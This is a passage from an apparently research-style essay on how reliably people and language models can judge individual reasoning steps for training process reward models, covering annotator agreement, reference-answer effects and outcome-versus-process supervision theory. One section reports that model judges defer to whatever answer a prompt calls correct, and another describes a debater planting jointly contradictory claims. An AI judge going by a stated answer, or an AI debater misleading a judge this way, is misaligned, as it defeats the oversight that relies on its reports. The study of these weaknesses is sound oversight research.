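The agreement columns cover only the solutions that the team kept. It discarded about 30 percent, nearly all because the annotators could not agree, so the percentages overstate agreement. Across all four sets, the first three annotators were unanimous on about 66 percent of the 3,400 solutions kept, or about 46 percent counting the discarded ones. Zheng and colleagues give only an overall discard rate, so the individual rows cannot be corrected in this way. If the harder problems lost more solutions, as seems likely, agreement falls more steeply with difficulty than the table shows.

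Unanimity among three people is also a stricter test than agreement between two. When three people split two against one, one of the three pairs still agrees, so unanimity rates can be roughly converted into pairwise rates. By that conversion, any two of the first three annotators agreed on 74 to 78 percent of the flawed grade-school solutions and 56 to 65 percent of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. DeepMind's 92 percent on grade-school problems is higher, but it excludes the labelers the researchers had removed.

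Annotators agreed much more often on solutions without errors, partly because there is only one way to approve a solution. In a flawed solution with nine steps, they could mark any of the nine as the first error, so three experts can all notice that something is wrong and still name different steps. The *ProcessBench* figures do not separate this kind of disagreement from the more serious kind, where one expert sees an error and another sees none.

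One small piece of evidence about the annotators' accuracy is that in fewer than 1 percent of cases, they settled on "no error" for a solution with a wrong final answer. The team discarded these cases too. Unless the answer key is wrong, such a solution must contain an error that every annotator missed, so shared misses of this kind were rare, though they were concentrated in the two hardest sets. But the annotators could see the right answer, so they could tell that these solutions contained an error. No similar check would expose an error they overlooked in a solution with the right answer.

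The last column of the table shows that nearly every right answer on grade-school problems came with sound reasoning, so checking the final answer is usually enough. On Omni-MATH, annotators found an error in more than half of the solutions that reached the right answer. Judging individual steps can therefore add the most on the hardest problems, where experts also agree least.

The 51.8 percent, however, comes from open models released in 2024 or earlier, which were much weaker than the best systems of 2026. The team also defined errors broadly, counting wrong calculations, invalid deductions and misunderstood concepts, but also "completeness errors", where a solution leaves out a condition or a necessary justification. Annotators did not have to record which kind they had found, so some of the flawed solutions may contain no false statement, only a gap that a strict reader would want filled.

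### Noticing an error and naming the step

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured detection and localization separately. They took physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions for testing AI systems, and had three leading models of early 2026 each write a solution in numbered steps. In a pilot before the main labeling, the lead author annotated nine solutions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently judged 18 solutions to other questions.

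Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0 percent of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 85.9 percent of the time on whether the solution contained an error. They agreed on which step contained the first error only 43.4 percent of the time. Counting neighboring steps as a match raised this to 64.3 percent.

The 85.9 percent agreement holds up reasonably well after correcting for chance. In the main study, 107 of 237 solutions contained an error. If the pilot had a similar mix, two people guessing at those rates would have agreed about half the time, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.7. Annotators in the pilot also rated each solution's coherence, but 92 percent of those ratings had the same value. Two people rating at random at that rate would agree about 85 percent of the time, so agreement on coherence was almost uninformative, and the team dropped the rating.

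The figure for the exact step is harder to interpret. If every flawed solution had one true first error, agreement of 43.4 percent would mean that the annotators identified it at most about 72 percent of the time on average. But Yeadon and colleagues report that neighboring steps were often both defensible as the first error. For example, a model might state a formula in step 4 that is wrong for the situation and put numbers into it in step 5. If one annotator marks step 4 and the other marks step 5, they have arguably noticed the same mistake. Disagreement of this kind is little evidence that the annotators misjudged the physics.

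Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement in the pilot discussion. A model often tries an approach, finds that it does not work and moves on. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether the failed attempt was a mistake or ordinary problem-solving. The team decided to count a false claim made during an attempt as an error, but not the attempt itself. For example, if a solution applies conservation of energy incorrectly and then abandons the approach, the incorrect step is the first error, even though nothing later depends on it. If that step was correct, abandoning the approach is not an error.

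The team also decided to label the earliest false step rather than the one most responsible for a wrong answer. In the training example, step 2 has a body falling from a height of 2R when the problem gives R, and the solution uses 2R from then on. Step 7 contains a separate mistake that determines the numerical answer, but the label goes to step 2. Annotators therefore don't have to make a second, less reliable judgment about which mistake mattered, but the label can point to a trivial mistake.

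Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 had a labeled error. In eight of these, the error was in an abandoned attempt or the model later repaired it. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had calculation slips that did not affect the answer. Only two had a substantive failure in the argument. One of these answered a question about whether fitting a mute to a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The model argued that the frequency goes down because an amplitude decreases. The amplitude was the wrong quantity to consider, but the answer was right because the mute's added mass does lower the frequency. No similar breakdown exists for Omni-MATH, so the 51.8 percent could include any proportion of harmless slips.

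For the main study, physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions before the team ran out of resources. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 produced a second set of labels by annotating the solutions and criticizing each other's verdicts. The physicists and the models agreed 95.6 percent of the time on the final answer and 79.3 percent on whether there was an error. Where both named a step, they named the same one 51.4 percent of the time. Picking steps at random would have given 15.1 percent, so the agreement beyond chance, on the same scale as kappa, is about 0.43. (The two are not quite the same, because Cohen's formula would use each side's actual habits in choosing steps.)

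The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label, and in all set the label for 42 of the 237 solutions, including 16 of the 24 that contain an error but reach the right answer. The physicists' label, the models' label and the final label marked the same step in only 19 of the 107 flawed solutions, though about a quarter of all solutions had no physicist's label. The team was careful and is open about its procedure, but where only close reading can find the error, the "true" label is mostly one well-informed person's decision.

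That person also had the reference answer, which Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge could make subtle errors easier to miss in solutions that reach the right answer. The reference answer itself was wrong or made no physical sense for 16 of the 99 questions that the team reviewed closely. The physicists found and corrected these, but an annotator who relies on the reference answer because the problem is too hard is unlikely to notice that it is wrong.

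### More time and repeated review

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HARD2VERIFY*, put far more work into each label. They collected 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. About four-fifths of the solutions are for problems that ask for an argument rather than a short final answer. After filtering, 200 solutions with 1,860 steps remained, and people labeled every step.

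The 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, could use the official solutions, the internet, mathematical software and language models. One person graded each solution, and three rounds of review followed to resolve disagreements. Grading took 90 minutes on average and review took 63, with some solutions taking up to four hours. The total was more than 500 hours, or about 15 minutes per step.

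Experts with that much time and help can catch subtle errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution to one shortlisted Olympiad problem presented an equality as general but proved it for only one input. The annotators noted that the equality "holds only at one point" and so could not support the conclusion drawn from it. The algebra was correct, so a reader who checked only that would have missed the error.

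Pandit and colleagues describe the hours and the rounds of review, but not how often the first graders and the reviewers agreed. The labels are probably among the best available for problems this hard. But a team of specialists produced them with official solutions and repeated chances to correct its work, so we can't tell from them how accurate the first judgments were.

These projects also use different labeling rules, which can sometimes reverse a step's label. Suppose a solution states a true result without deriving it. Under the physics study's rules, this is not an error, because a missing justification does not make a claim false. In *ProcessBench*, it can be an error if the justification was necessary. Under OpenAI's labeling instructions, the step would be negative if a reader could not easily check it. In *Hard2Verify*, annotators had to confirm that every theorem's conditions were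 met and that any "similar argument" was in fact similar, and they marked steps wrong for making an unfounded leap.

Steps after the first error are another example. If a solution calculates x = 2 when x is 3, and then reasons correctly from 2, Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of the later steps debatable and leave them unlabeled. Pandit and colleagues count them all as wrong, as a strict competition judge would. Neither choice is mistaken, but the claim that people can tell whether a step is correct is incomplete without a definition of "correct". A good part of the disagreement in the physics pilot came from not defining it.

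### Logic puzzles

Agreement appears much higher in a study of logic puzzles. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, altered 25 well-known puzzles in 149 ways to test whether models would account for the change. In one altered puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The question is how likely two of them are to collide, and the answer is zero, since they all walk the same way. Models tended to solve the familiar version, in which each ant chooses between two directions, and answered 3/4.

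Three evaluators divided the models' reasoning into sentences and sorted each into one of five categories: sound, a wrong conclusion from a right premise, a wrong conclusion from a wrong premise, a right conclusion reached by luck, or a restatement. The three pairs of evaluators agreed 90, 93 and 89 percent of the time, an average of about 91 percent. These figures aren't corrected for chance, but chance explains little of the agreement. About half of the sentences were sound and slightly under a fifth were restatements, so evaluators sorting at random in those proportions would agree around 30 percent of the time. That would put kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, above 0.8.

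So people can judge steps very consistently in some material. A puzzle like this contains all the information the reader needs, and noticing that the model has misread the question about the ants takes attention but no specialist knowledge. The evaluators also had a rule to mark an error when in doubt, and sharing such a rule raises agreement whether or not it improves accuracy.

The 91 percent is not comparable with the 43.4 percent from physics, because the evaluators judged every sentence, while the physicists had to pick one step out of many. Suppose two people read a ten-step solution, and one places the first error at step 4 and the other at step 5. If every step from the first error onward counts as wrong, they give the same verdict on nine of the ten steps. Their agreement is 90 percent when counted by step and zero when counted by first error. The count by step may be more relevant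 for training a PRM, since each step label is a separate training example, but it greatly overstates how well people agree on exactly where an argument first goes wrong.

### Mathematicians and students reading flawed proofs

Several studies in mathematics education come closer to measuring accuracy, because the researchers knew in advance which arguments were flawed. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) showed four short arguments written by other students to eight undergraduates studying mathematics or mathematics teaching. Each argument was meant to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n, but only one did.

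Because the theorem is true, the students could not reject an argument by looking at its conclusion, and neither can a labeler reading a solution with the right answer. For example, someone might argue invalidly that n² is 3 times some whole number k, so n × n = 3k, so 3 divides n. The first two statements are correct and the conclusion is true, but the last step needs the fact that 3 is prime, which the argument never uses. The same reasoning would "prove" that if 4 divides n², then 4 divides n, which is false for n = 6.

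Without help, the students did no better than chance. Selden and Selden found that they tended to focus on surface features such as notation and calculation, and that some gave weight to errors in parts of an argument that didn't affect whether it worked. The sample is tiny, with only 32 verdicts. But Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, cite similar results for students judging arguments in real analysis, and for schoolteachers, who often accepted invalid arguments as proofs. They also cite a study in which successful undergraduates mostly knew that a list of examples is not a proof, but many still accepted invalid deductions, and step labeling requires checking deductions.

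Research mathematicians do much better. Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, observed eight of them judging purported proofs, including the same four arguments. According to Inglis and Alcock, they were unanimous on two of the four, while one mathematician dissented on the third and two on the fourth. If the majority was right each time, 29 of the 32 verdicts were correct, or 91 percent, compared with about half for the students. That is good evidence that expertise makes a large difference, though three errors in 32 verdicts would still be a surprisingly high rate for professionals reading a few lines of elementary number theory.

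The gap exists partly because written proofs usually don't state why a line follows from earlier ones. Inglis and Alcock divide the reader's task into noticing that a justification is needed, working out which one the writer had in mind, and deciding whether it is valid. They recorded eye movements and found that mathematicians looked back and forth between consecutive lines more than beginning undergraduates did, while the undergraduates spent proportionately more time on surface features. Judging a step therefore largely means judging a justification that the reader has had to infer. Experts don't always reconstruct that justification fully. Weber saw mathematicians use informal arguments and try out examples as well as construct rigorous proofs. A step that holds in a few examples is probably true, but it may not follow from the earlier steps.

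Experts also apply different standards. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument in undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, which suggests a difference in standards more than in competence. Those who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. A plausible reason is that a reader who rejects an argument can usually point to a particular flaw, while one who accepts it has only failed to find any.

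Experts' judgments can also depend on who they think wrote an argument. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews in which nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether the researchers attributed them to a fellow mathematician or to an undergraduate. Labelers usually know that a model wrote the solution, and they may well fill in its gaps less charitably than they would a colleague's, or more charitably once they have seen the model do well.

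By contrast, Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found strong agreement among 94 mathematicians that typical proofs using standard methods of inference were valid. The mathematicians disagreed about an argument based on a picture and another that relied on a computer, but they considered both unusual and knew that colleagues might disagree with them. The agreement on typical proofs fits *ProcessBench*, where annotators rarely differed over solutions that turned out to be sound. The study is weaker evidence that mathematicians would agree on where a typical-looking but flawed argument goes wrong.

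Mathematicians nevertheless have a well-earned reputation for eventually reaching agreement. Selden and Selden report from experience that two mathematicians who disagree about a proof go through it together, expanding the doubtful part until they either accept the longer version or find a mistake that neither can fix. A labeling project that counts independent votes leaves out this discussion. Some of the solutions that *ProcessBench* dropped because annotators disagreed might have received a sound label after ten minutes of discussion. The review rounds behind *Hard2Verify* are closer to the mathematicians' practice, and they are part of the reason its labels took about fifteen minutes per step.

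## Whether a step is easier to judge than a whole solution

Labels as careful as those in *Hard2Verify* are not easy to produce. But the premise that steps are easy to judge only requires that judging a step be easier than some alternative, and people who argue about this premise often have different alternatives in mind.

"Easier" can mean that the judge does less work or makes fewer mistakes. An auditor can compare the closing balance in a company's books with its bank statement in a minute, while checking every entry might take a week. But the quicker check would miss two wrong entries that cancel out. It also matters whether judging a reasoning step is being compared with checking the final answer, judging the whole argument or solving the problem oneself, because evidence about one of these comparisons does not settle the others.

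### Compared with checking the answer

When an answer key exists, checking a solution against it takes less human effort than having someone read the solution. In DeepMind's experiments, training on final answers used one to four tokens of human-written text per question (a token is a word or part of a word), while training on worked solutions used hundreds and led to nearly the same rate of wrong answers.

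The chip-layout example from Uesato and colleagues extends this point to work that has no answer key but has measurable results, such as power consumption and area. To judge one decision, such as where to put a block of memory, an engineer has to predict how it will affect the wiring and the blocks that are not yet in place. Measuring the finished layout takes less expertise and is surely more accurate about power consumption than the engineer's forecast, so the ease premise fails here in both senses. Requiring approval of each decision could also make the chip worse, because the system would lose any good move that its supervisors did not understand.

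Their rule recommends outcome-based feedback only where the measure of success is both reliable and complete, and a reliable measure can be incomplete. Power and area, for example, can be measured reliably, but they don't show whether anyone can later modify the design. Uesato and colleagues give the example of question answering, where a correct answer is of limited use to someone who cannot see its sources. In teaching, the working matters as much as the result. The final answer is easy to check in these cases, but checking it leaves out part of what people want to know.

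Checking only the final answer also misses bad reasoning behind a correct one. A judge who reads the steps has some chance of catching it and so can make fewer mistakes, but this takes far more work.

In practice, the two kinds of checking can blend. Uesato and colleagues point out that someone rating a step may judge it directly or rely on an evaluation of its results. A chess coach, for example, can criticize a move because it weakens the position or because the player went on to lose. Similarly, a labeler who knows the right answer can reject a step because it leads to the wrong number.

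### What a known answer does to a judge

Yeadon and colleagues tested how much seeing the answer changes judgments of the reasoning. They used eight language models as judges, ranging from fairly weak ones such as Qwen3-32B to Fable 5, a leading model of 2026. Each model read the 237 physics solutions that the team had labeled and reported whether each contained an error and, if so, where the first one was. The researchers varied what else the models saw.

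| What the models saw | Balanced accuracy | Flawed solutions with first error named exactly | Flawed solutions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, no reference answer | 63.7% | 26.1% | 38.3% |
| Whole solution and the correct answer | 79.6% | 37.9% | 16.5% |
| One step at a time, no reference answer | 61.4% | 19.6% | 42.2% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes, so guessing gives 50 percent. Giving the judge the correct answer raised balanced accuracy by 16 points. When the researchers gave the same answer but described it as unverified, balanced accuracy was 71.2 percent, between the results with no answer and with the answer presented as correct.

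Nearly all the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with wrong answers. On those 83 solutions, the models' detection rate rose by 29.9 points. On the 24 solutions that contained an error but reached the correct answer, it fell by 8.3 points (95 percent interval −19.6 to +3.0). So there is no evidence that the answer helped with these solutions, and there were too few of them to establish that it did harm. The prompt had warned the models that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning.

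Flagging a solution exactly when its final answer is wrong, without checking the reasoning, would have done better than the average model. This rule catches 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and raises no false alarms, for a balanced accuracy of 88.8 percent, but it cannot locate an error and misses all 24 flawed solutions with correct answers. The models' results look partly like this rule's. Without the answer, Fable 5 scored 84.4 percent and Qwen3-32B scored 52.8 percent. With the answer, they caught 98.8 and 96.2 percent of the flawed solutions whose answers were wrong.

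The researchers then changed the answer they showed to seven of the models, while keeping the solutions the same. For 82 solutions with wrong answers, they presented the solution's own wrong answer as the correct one. The models flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when shown the true answer, and 38.9 points less often than when shown no answer. In 177 cases, a model shown no answer had correctly located the first error. The models passed the solution in 2 of those cases when shown the true answer, and in 98 when shown the false one.

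Conversely, for 50 sound solutions, the models flagged errors 58 percentage points more often when the prompt presented a wrong answer as correct. In 83 percent of the newly flagged cases, the model placed the error in a middle step rather than at the conclusion. Skill did little to prevent these misjudgments. Fable 5 flagged 83 percent of the wrong-answer solutions when it saw no answer, but only 19 percent when the prompt endorsed their conclusions.

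Some of this deference is reasonable. As Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge, reasoning is more likely to be sound if a trustworthy source confirms its answer. But a judge who relies on that confirmation is no longer judging the step independently.

How much of this applies to human labelers is uncertain. Anyone with the correct answer can spot a wrong conclusion without reading the working, so tests that give human judges the answer also need to separate solutions with right answers from those with wrong ones. The labelers in both of the first experiments had the answer. The effects may be quite different in size in people. Language models may give unusual weight to a prompt that describes an answer as correct, whereas the physicists on this project rejected some of the reference answers, though they were examining the questions closely and not labeling at speed. But careful reading takes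 effort, and a person who sees that the answer matches may stop checking. DeepMind's raters agreed poorly about solutions with correct answers, which is consistent with either possibility.

### Compared with judging the whole argument

If there is no answer to check, the alternative to judging steps is judging the whole argument. Lightman and colleagues remark that this amounts to finding the first mistake. That is about right for sound solutions, because a careful reader has to check every step before approving one, whether they give a single verdict or one for each step.

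For flawed solutions, the equivalence is less exact. A reader who finds a false theorem at step 7 can reject the solution immediately, but has to check the first six steps to be sure that step 7 is the first mistake. A reader can also know that a solution is wrong without finding any mistake in it. For example, if a solution derives a formula for the number of ways to seat *n* guests, and the formula gives 3 for two guests in two chairs, the reader knows the formula is wrong but not which step is wrong. In Yeadon and colleagues' pilot, the physicists agreed much more about whether there was an error than about where it was.

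The remark also assumes that a correct solution is one with no wrong steps. A journal referee may accept a proof with a slip that the author can obviously fix, but a first-error label would mark that proof as flawed.

Labeling a whole solution step by step takes at least as much work as judging it once, though each step takes less work than the whole. Judging steps separately is still useful when a piece of work is too long for one person to read, since several people can judge different parts. It may also reduce mistakes if it directs attention to lines that a reader would otherwise skim. Dividing the text doesn't guarantee either benefit, because a person who judges one part may need to know the rest.

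A geometry proof might begin, "We may assume that the triangle is acute." This is harmless if the other triangles follow by a similar argument or if the proof deals with them later. Otherwise it is a serious gap, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone. DeepMind's definition of a major mistake also depends on the rest of the solution. The *ProcessBench* annotators had doctoral-level expertise but still had difficulty when they did not know how to solve a problem, which suggests that checking a step sometimes requires much of the work of solving the problem.

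The last row of the table above gives some evidence about the effect of missing context. In that condition, a model saw the problem and the solution only up to the current step, and had to decide whether that step introduced the first error. Yeadon and colleagues counted a solution as flagged if the model objected to any step. The models did slightly worse than when they read the whole solution at once, and they named the exact step less often.

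The researchers caution that this condition changes several things at once. It hides the later steps, breaks up the text and asks for a separate decision at each step, which gives false alarms more chances to accumulate. But the averages suggest that accuracy fell mostly because the models missed more errors. A balanced accuracy of 61.4 percent with 42.2 percent of errors missed implies that the models wrongly flagged about 35 percent of the sound solutions, almost the same rate as when they read whole solutions. One possible reason for the missed errors is that later lines can expose an earlier mistake. For example, a wrong sign at step 3 may be easy to overlook until step 9 produces a negative mass.

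This is weak evidence against the premise that judging a step leads to fewer mistakes than judging a whole solution. Balanced accuracy fell by only 2.3 points, and the models did not read less, because each prompt repeated all the earlier steps. Human labelers who stop at the first error can usually look ahead to later steps, and a person might gain more than a model from concentrating on one step.

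### People who judged parts and wholes

No published experiment seems to have had the same people judge individual steps and whole solutions separately, so we can't directly compare how well they do each. In the user study for *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), each participant judged whether ten model-written explanations were correct and named the faulty step in any that were not. Participants did both in one reading, so we can't tell from the study whether one task alone would have been easier.

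Ought (2020) came closer, in an experiment on film reviews by Roger Ebert. Someone who had read a whole review wrote a claim about it that was very likely to be true or very likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations", and supported it with quotations. Another reader added quotations against it. Judges without access to the full review then rated either the bare claim, a one-step argument from quotations to the claim, or a single step of a longer argument. In the longer argument, quotations supported subclaims, which in turn supported the claim. Ought counted it as valid only if every step passed.

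Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. One-step arguments led to the right verdict on 65 percent of claims, and divided arguments on 69 percent. Ought chose the cutoffs behind these figures after seeing the data, and other cutoffs lowered the accuracy for divided arguments to 59 or 55 percent. Ought says the results do not show whether the two versions differ significantly. Any gain in accuracy from dividing the arguments also required many more judgments, about 32 per claim instead of about 7. The judges disagreed widely about individual steps.

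Several of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim, that a film "features a group of high-school activists", came with quotations in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate. The evidence for this was spread across the review and no short quotation could convey it, so even a careful judge could get the step wrong.

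Other steps were too complicated even though they were short. The conclusion of one argument was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but the reviewer wanted people to see its artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap between the subclaims and the conclusion. Ought proposes making each step simpler, which requires larger arguments with more steps. This would probably help judges catch gaps like that one, but it could leave them with even less of the context they need to read "brats" correctly.

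### What a step label is worth to the learner

A different argument for step labels is that they give the model more information about each solution judged. When a solution fails, a model trained on outcomes has to work out which part was responsible, a difficulty called *credit assignment*. Lightman and colleagues argue that this is especially hard on difficult problems. If 95 of 100 solutions fail, learning that one more has failed adds very little information. A label marking the first error also shows, for example, that the first six steps were sound and the seventh was not. For a ten-step solution, this label has eleven possible values, including "no error", while a verdict on the whole solution has two.

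None of this makes a step easier to judge. But if a reader without an answer key has to look for mistakes anyway, recording the first one gives the learner more information for about the same effort. This is a better argument for step labels than the claim that steps are easier to judge, and its strength depends on how much the extra information helps the learner.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) suggests that process supervision may be worth less than people think. The paper compares two learners that each receive a fixed collection of solutions and can't try new ones. One receives the true reward for every step (process supervision), and the other receives only the total (outcome supervision). In the paper's method, the second learner fits a model of step rewards whose sums match the totals, then learns from the model's estimates as if they were step labels.

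Totals can reveal their parts when the parts recur in different combinations. If steps A and B together earn 2, and A and C together earn 1, then B is worth 1 more than C. The danger is that errors cancel, with the model rating A too high and B too low by the same amount. If the data contain many different ways to reach and to continue from the same situation, such errors will not cancel every time, and the mismatched totals will expose them. For any method of choosing steps, called a policy and written $\pi$, the resulting error satisfies, with high probability,

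$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathsf{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

The left side is the gap between the policy's estimated and true average reward. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of solutions in the data, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward models under consideration, which must include the true one. The coverage term $C_{\mathsf{sa}}$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some step in some situation and how often $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$, the policy that produced the data, did so.

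Covering single steps is a much weaker requirement than covering whole solutions. Suppose the data come from choosing at random between two options at each of 20 stages, the situation at each stage does not depend on earlier choices, and $\pi$ always takes the first option. The ratio is 2 for any single step but $2^{20}$, about a million, for the whole sequence. Jia and colleagues prove that single-step coverage is enough for outcome supervision, which researchers had expected to require whole-solution coverage. Outcome supervision therefore needs no more data than process supervision, up to factors that grow as a power of $H$.

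Those factors can still be large. If the solutions become ten times as long and nothing else changes, keeping this bound fixed takes a thousand times as much data. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses a simple construction to prove a lower bound for learning from outcomes. At each of $H$ steps, one of two options is slightly better, and the learner sees only a final result of 0 or $H$. With 20 steps, for example, the better option might raise the average result by 0.1, while each individual result is either 0 or 20. So the advantage Lightman and colleagues measured for step labels is compatible with the theorem. Jia and colleagues suggest instead that such gaps come from weaknesses in the training algorithms.

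The coverage condition is also harder to meet in written reasoning. For a language model, the situation at each point is usually defined as all the text so far, so the final situation contains the whole solution. Jia and colleagues note that covering single steps then amounts to covering whole solutions. The two kinds of supervision may still have similar guarantees, but those guarantees can require an enormous amount of data for both.

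The result also changes when the learner has to choose what to try. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step problem whose reward depends on $d$ numerical features. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with $d$ if the learner sees only outcomes, but is roughly $d^2$ if it sees step rewards. The paper also proves that outcomes are enough for efficient learning under a suitable coverage condition, so the advantage of step labels depends on the problem.

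These theorems count the examples needed and assume the feedback is right on average. They don't account for how long a person takes to judge a step or how often the judgment is wrong. If step labels halve the number of solutions needed but each solution takes an expert ten times as long to label, the expert spends five times as long overall. Labels that are easy to collect may still teach the learner little.

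The total reward in Jia and colleagues' theorem is also more informative than an answer key, because it is the sum of the true rewards of all the steps. If those rewards measure sound reasoning, the solution with "2 days in a day" gets a lower total than a sound solution with the same answer, whereas both get full marks under an answer key. To supply that total, someone would have to judge the reasoning by reading the solution for mistakes.

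## How an argument can fail although each step looks right

A person who approves every step of an argument still hasn't judged the whole argument. The composition premise, that people can rely on a conclusion if every step passes competent review, holds for strict proofs. Most written reasoning is looser, and it can fail because of how the steps fit together, a fault that no step label records. Reviewers can also miss a fault within a single step, and a longer argument gives them more chances to do so.

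### Faults between steps

Suppose a trader buys two options on the same share, one that pays out if the price rises and one that pays out if it falls. The trader might reason that if the price rises a lot, the first option will pay more than the pair cost, and if it falls a lot, the second will, so the purchase makes money whatever the price does. Both "if" statements are true, but the argument leaves out the case where the price barely moves and the trader loses money. The last step is therefore invalid, and a careful reviewer would reject it. But the reviewer would have to think of a case that isn't on the page, which is harder than checking what is written there. Ought's judges had similar trouble noticing missing evidence.

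An unstated assumption is hard to spot for the same reason. If a hospital's mains supply fails one day in 100 and its backup generator fails one day in 100, an engineer might multiply the two rates and conclude that both will fail on the same day once in 10,000 days. Both rates may be well documented and the arithmetic correct, but the conclusion holds only if the failures are unrelated, and a flooded basement can cut off both supplies at once.

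A term can also change its meaning between steps. Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people about physics problems while at OpenAI, described a real case in an interview with Daniel Filan. The problem was about how the water level changes when floating icebergs containing different things melt. One debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice plus the air bubble inside it. Each use sounded natural in context, so a judge who saw only one part of the argument had no reason to object. This kind of shift can produce a wrong number. Suppose an iceberg takes up 1,000 liters, of which 100 are air, and ice weighs 0.92 kilograms per liter. "The iceberg has a volume of 1,000 liters" is true of the whole object, and "the iceberg weighs 0.92 kilograms per liter" is true of the ice. Multiplying the two figures gives 920 kilograms, but the 900 liters of ice weigh only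 828.

Small approximations can add up, as they did in the engineering estimate with twenty steps. If a journey has twelve legs of 14 minutes each and a planner rounds each leg to the nearest ten minutes, every rounding is correct, but the total is two hours instead of two hours and 48 minutes. If half the legs had taken six minutes instead, the errors would have canceled exactly. Whether the approximations matter depends on whether their errors are in the same direction, which nobody can tell from one leg.

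Finally, two steps can each be believable even though they cannot both be true. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe a debater who makes two claims, A and B, that would jointly refute the correct answer. An opponent who is sure of the answer knows that at least one claim is false, but may not know which, and so gives each a 50 percent chance of being true. A judge who treats those ratings as independent would infer a 25 percent chance that both are true, although the opponent knows that the chance is zero. Barnes and Christiano propose rating each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so that A gets 50 percent and B, given A, gets zero. Labelers who stop at the first error similarly judge each step only after accepting the earlier ones.

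### Labels after the first error

If a labeler judges each step by assuming the earlier ones are right, it becomes unclear how to label the steps that follow an error. Suppose a solution uses 60 liters as the capacity of a car's fuel tank when the problem gives 50. The next step calculates that at 10 kilometers per liter the car can go 600 kilometers, and the one after concludes that a 550-kilometer trip needs no stop for fuel. Both steps follow from the 60 liters, but both are false. A labeler asked whether they are correct, given what comes before, could defend either answer. Standard logic doesn't settle the question, because the solution now contradicts the problem and every statement follows from a contradiction.

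The labeling projects settled this with rules, and each rule has a drawback. Marking every later step wrong is consistent, but it also penalizes lines that have nothing to do with the tank, such as "the trip starts at 8 a.m." Leaving later steps unlabeled avoids this, but then the PRM is trained without labeled examples of steps that come after a mistake, although it will have to score such steps in new solutions. Recording which earlier steps each step relies on, and rejecting only the steps that rely on the false one, would be more accurate but much more work for the labeler.

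Backtracking, where a model abandons an attempt and returns to an earlier point, makes it unclear what counts as the first error. Suppose a model writes "x is 7" in step 4, finds in step 5 that 7 doesn't fit the equation, and in step 6 goes back to step 3 and solves the equation properly. Under the rule in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study, step 4 is an error, although the final answer doesn't depend on it. If the model had written "let's try 7" instead, the solution would contain no error.

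If step 4 counts as the first error, a labeler who stops there never labels the derivation that worked. A labeler who marks every later step wrong teaches the PRM to penalize the correction along with the mistake, although developers presumably want models to correct themselves. If a PRM gives step 4 a score of 0.1 and multiplies the step scores, the solution cannot score above 0.1 however good the rest is. Solutions that recovered from an error were common among the flawed solutions with correct answers in the physics study. Labelers could instead look for the first error that the model never repairs, but they would have to read the whole solution to identify it, and so would lose much of the time saved by stopping early.

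### What it means when every step passes

Now suppose every flaw does sit in one identifiable step, and a reviewer catches a flawed step 80 percent of the time and wrongly flags a sound one 3 percent of the time. (These rates are made up for illustration.) A solution passes only if the reviewer flags nothing. A sound solution of 20 steps passes with probability 0.97 to the twentieth power, or about 54 percent. A 20-step solution with one flawed step passes only if the reviewer misses the flaw and raises no false alarm on the other 19 steps, which happens about 11 percent of the time. If half of all solutions have one flaw and the rest have none, about 83 percent of those that pass are sound (0.54 / (0.54 + 0.11)).

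| | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound solutions that pass | 54% | 4.8% |
| Solutions with one flaw that pass | 11% | 1.0% |
| Share of passing solutions that are sound, if half of all solutions have one flaw | 83% | 83% |
| Share of passing solutions that are sound, if each step has a 3.4% chance of being flawed | 87% | 48% |

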